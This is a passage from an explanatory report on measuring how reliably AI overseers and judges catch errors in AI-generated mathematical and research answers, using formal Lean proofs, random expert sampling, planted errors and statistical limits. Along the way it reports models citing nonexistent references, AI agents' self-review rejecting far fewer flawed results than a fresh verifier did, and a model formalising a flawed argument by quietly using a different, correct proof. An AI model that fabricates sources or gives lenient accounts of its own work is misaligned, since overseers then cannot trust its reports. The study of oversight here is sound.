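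Sampling error is too small to explain the difference between the checked questions and the exam. If the checked questions had been a random sample, their 95% interval would run from 6% to 19%, compared with 21% to 42% for the exam.

The exam figure is also uncertain, because auditors have found many wrong reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The validator accepted 49 answers that were counted as wrong, and some of them may have been right. If so, precision on the exam was higher than 31%, and the fall from it was larger.

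The two sets of questions also led to different mistakes. Many of the wrong answers that the validator accepted cited nonexistent references, which it had no way to look up. Models probably had less reason to invent citations on exam questions with short, exact answers. Reweighting by difficulty would not have corrected for this difference.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the questions may have been neglected rather than hard. Well-known lists of open problems also contain neglected questions. GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but one of them, number 397, had already been set in a Chinese team selection test in 2012 (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). A reference answer to such questions already exists and only has to be found.

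### Formal proofs as late reference answers

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes supply the missing reference answer. If someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a formal language, a small trusted program can check every step. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof of it, found with the AI model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Any overseer's verdict on the proof recorded before the certification could then be scored.

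Some of the results in OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 came with machine-checkable proofs, and the rest need human readers to check them. The release contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with machine-checkable proofs, or 34%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results had such proofs.

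A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which draws on Retraction Watch, explains that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

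These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has checked all the others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts linked to his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those he looked at had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

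Formal proof is also limited as a source of reference answers because it certifies only correct results. Suppose that 20 of the 372 results are wrong and that 156 have a formal proof. All 20 wrong results are then among the other 216, where the error rate is 9% instead of 5%. An overseer that accepted everything would score 100% on the 156 certified results. Those results can measure an overseer's sensitivity (how often it accepts correct results) but not its specificity (how often it rejects wrong ones), which matters most if the worry is undetected errors. Wrong results become known only when someone finds the mistake or proves the opposite.

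Even the sensitivity might not carry over. Results with a formal proof probably come from areas that Lean's library already covers extensively, or have arguments that are easier to spell out, and either could make them easier for an overseer too. The other extreme is OpenAI's proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI has kept the proof's 1,147 pages private since announcing it in October, and that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

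The problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve are also missing. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and hasn't said which ones went unsolved. Some of the omitted attempts may have been correct, and without them nobody can tell how many correct answers OpenAI's screening rejected.

### What a formal check certifies

A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that the accompanying written argument is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT-6 a flawed argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation.

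Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one place, the paper claims a bound that requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. They claim only that the code doesn't confirm the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. An overseer that rejected a flawed paper about a true theorem would be right if it had been asked to judge the paper's argument, but wrong if it had been asked whether the theorem was true.

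The same difficulty arises in an audit of 11 other OpenAI preprints. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking system Liu helped develop, found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held. An overseer that accepted all 11 preprints would have been wrong every time if a correct answer requires the whole argument to be sound, but right every time if only the conclusion matters. The preprints weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for the release.

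The formal statement can also differ from the question people meant to ask. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that researchers translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, which the researchers fixed before publication. Contributors to another collection, of 3,604 formal statements, have made 511 such corrections. A correct proof of a mistranslated statement may not answer the original question, so it mattered that the Lean groups certified the statement of the Riemann hypothesis as well as its proof.

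Formal proofs that cover only part of a result cause a similar problem. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of OpenAI's families and labelled 19 as having a formal proof of the headline result. On closer inspection, the code for at least two of the 19 proved only part of that result. Researchers who used such labels as reference answers would credit an overseer for accepting claims that no one had verified.

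### Checking a random sample

People who rely on an overseer can pick deployment answers at random and pay experts to determine whether they are correct, rather than wait for the correct answers to become known. This avoids the bias in UQ's checks, as long as the experts report the answers they can't settle instead of replacing them with others. If they can't settle 20 out of 100, the share of correct answers in the sample is known only to within a 20-point range.

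The sample has to include rejected answers, because experts who see only accepted ones can estimate precision but not how many correct answers the overseer rejected. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), which compares AI proofs with human ones, covered both groups. Experts reviewed all 29 cases that an AI checker had flagged as errors and confirmed 26. They also reviewed a random sample of the proofs that the checker had classed as valid but different from the human version, where any missed errors would be.

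Measuring sensitivity takes many expert checks when correct answers are rare. In UQ, the validator rejected 3,807 answers and accepted about 20 correct ones, if the checked answers are representative. If 1% of the rejected answers were correct, the validator would have missed 38 correct answers, and its sensitivity would be 34%. An expert who checked 200 randomly chosen rejections would then find about two correct answers. But finding two in 200 is compatible with 5 to 136 correct answers among all the rejections, which puts sensitivity between 13% and 81%. Experts could narrow this range by checking more of the answers that narrowly failed, such as those rejected only at the last stage, and giving each of them less weight in the estimate.

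Audits of non-random samples are much harder to interpret. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), AI agents reviewed their own mathematical results and rejected 3 out of 831. A fresh AI verifier later re-examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, or about 10%, which strongly suggests that self-review was too lenient. The 206 included every available result from some tasks but mostly selected ones from others, so the paper warns against treating 10% as an estimate for the whole set. Even a random sample gives less information when its answers are related. For example, a single sign error invalidated three OpenAI manuscripts, so checking those three gives less information than checking three unrelated ones.

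### Planting known errors

Another option is to plant known errors among the real answers and count how many the overseer catches. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All the systems together caught 93, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also add up when systems are pooled. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

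Planting errors can measure an overseer's specificity even on questions that nobody can answer. If someone changes a valid step in a proof to an invalid one, the altered proof is wrong whether or not the theorem is true. There is no similar way to measure sensitivity, because nobody can supply a known correct answer to an unsolved question.

The overseer may reject an altered answer because of a flaw that was already in the original, not because of the planted error. Comparing its verdicts on the original and altered versions helps separate the two. If it rejects 60% of the originals and 75% of the altered versions, the planted errors raised the rejection rate by only 15 percentage points.

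The larger difficulty is that planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Litvak says it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) warns that inserted errors can be esoteric or unnatural. Suppose an overseer catches 71% of planted errors and also finds 50 real ones. If it is equally good at finding both, there were about 70 real errors and it missed 20. If it catches only 40% of the real ones, there were 125 and it missed 75. One reason to take the second possibility seriously is that AI judges caught the false citations described earlier less often when a model had written them.

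### How many expert labels a judge can save

Expert labels are the main cost of all this, so it is tempting to collect a few and let an AI judge label the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on what this can save. They considered methods that estimate a model's accuracy from a random sample of expert-labelled answers and any number of judge verdicts, and that are right on average. However many verdicts the judge supplies, the expert labels are worth at most

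1 / (1 − correlation²)

times their actual number, where the correlation is between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

If the judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the model's answers, but no more often than the model is right, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge rejects all of the model's wrong answers and one in nine of its correct ones. The judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time, yet 100 expert labels combined with its verdicts are only as informative as 180 expert labels alone. In experiments with MMLU and a set of chatbot conversations, judges rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

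The limit of one half doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as with a proof that a computer can check. It also doesn't cover methods that model how the judge's errors vary from question to question. But a judge can also fall far short of the limit. On the exam, the UQ validator agreed with the reference answers much more often than the models were right, so the limit didn't apply to it. Yet its squared correlation with the truth was only 0.05, so using it would make 100 expert labels about as informative as 105.

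The overseer's own verdicts don't reduce the number of answers that must be checked to estimate its precision. The sample contains only answers it accepted, so its verdicts are all the same and can't help separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. A second judge might help, but the same formula limits how much.
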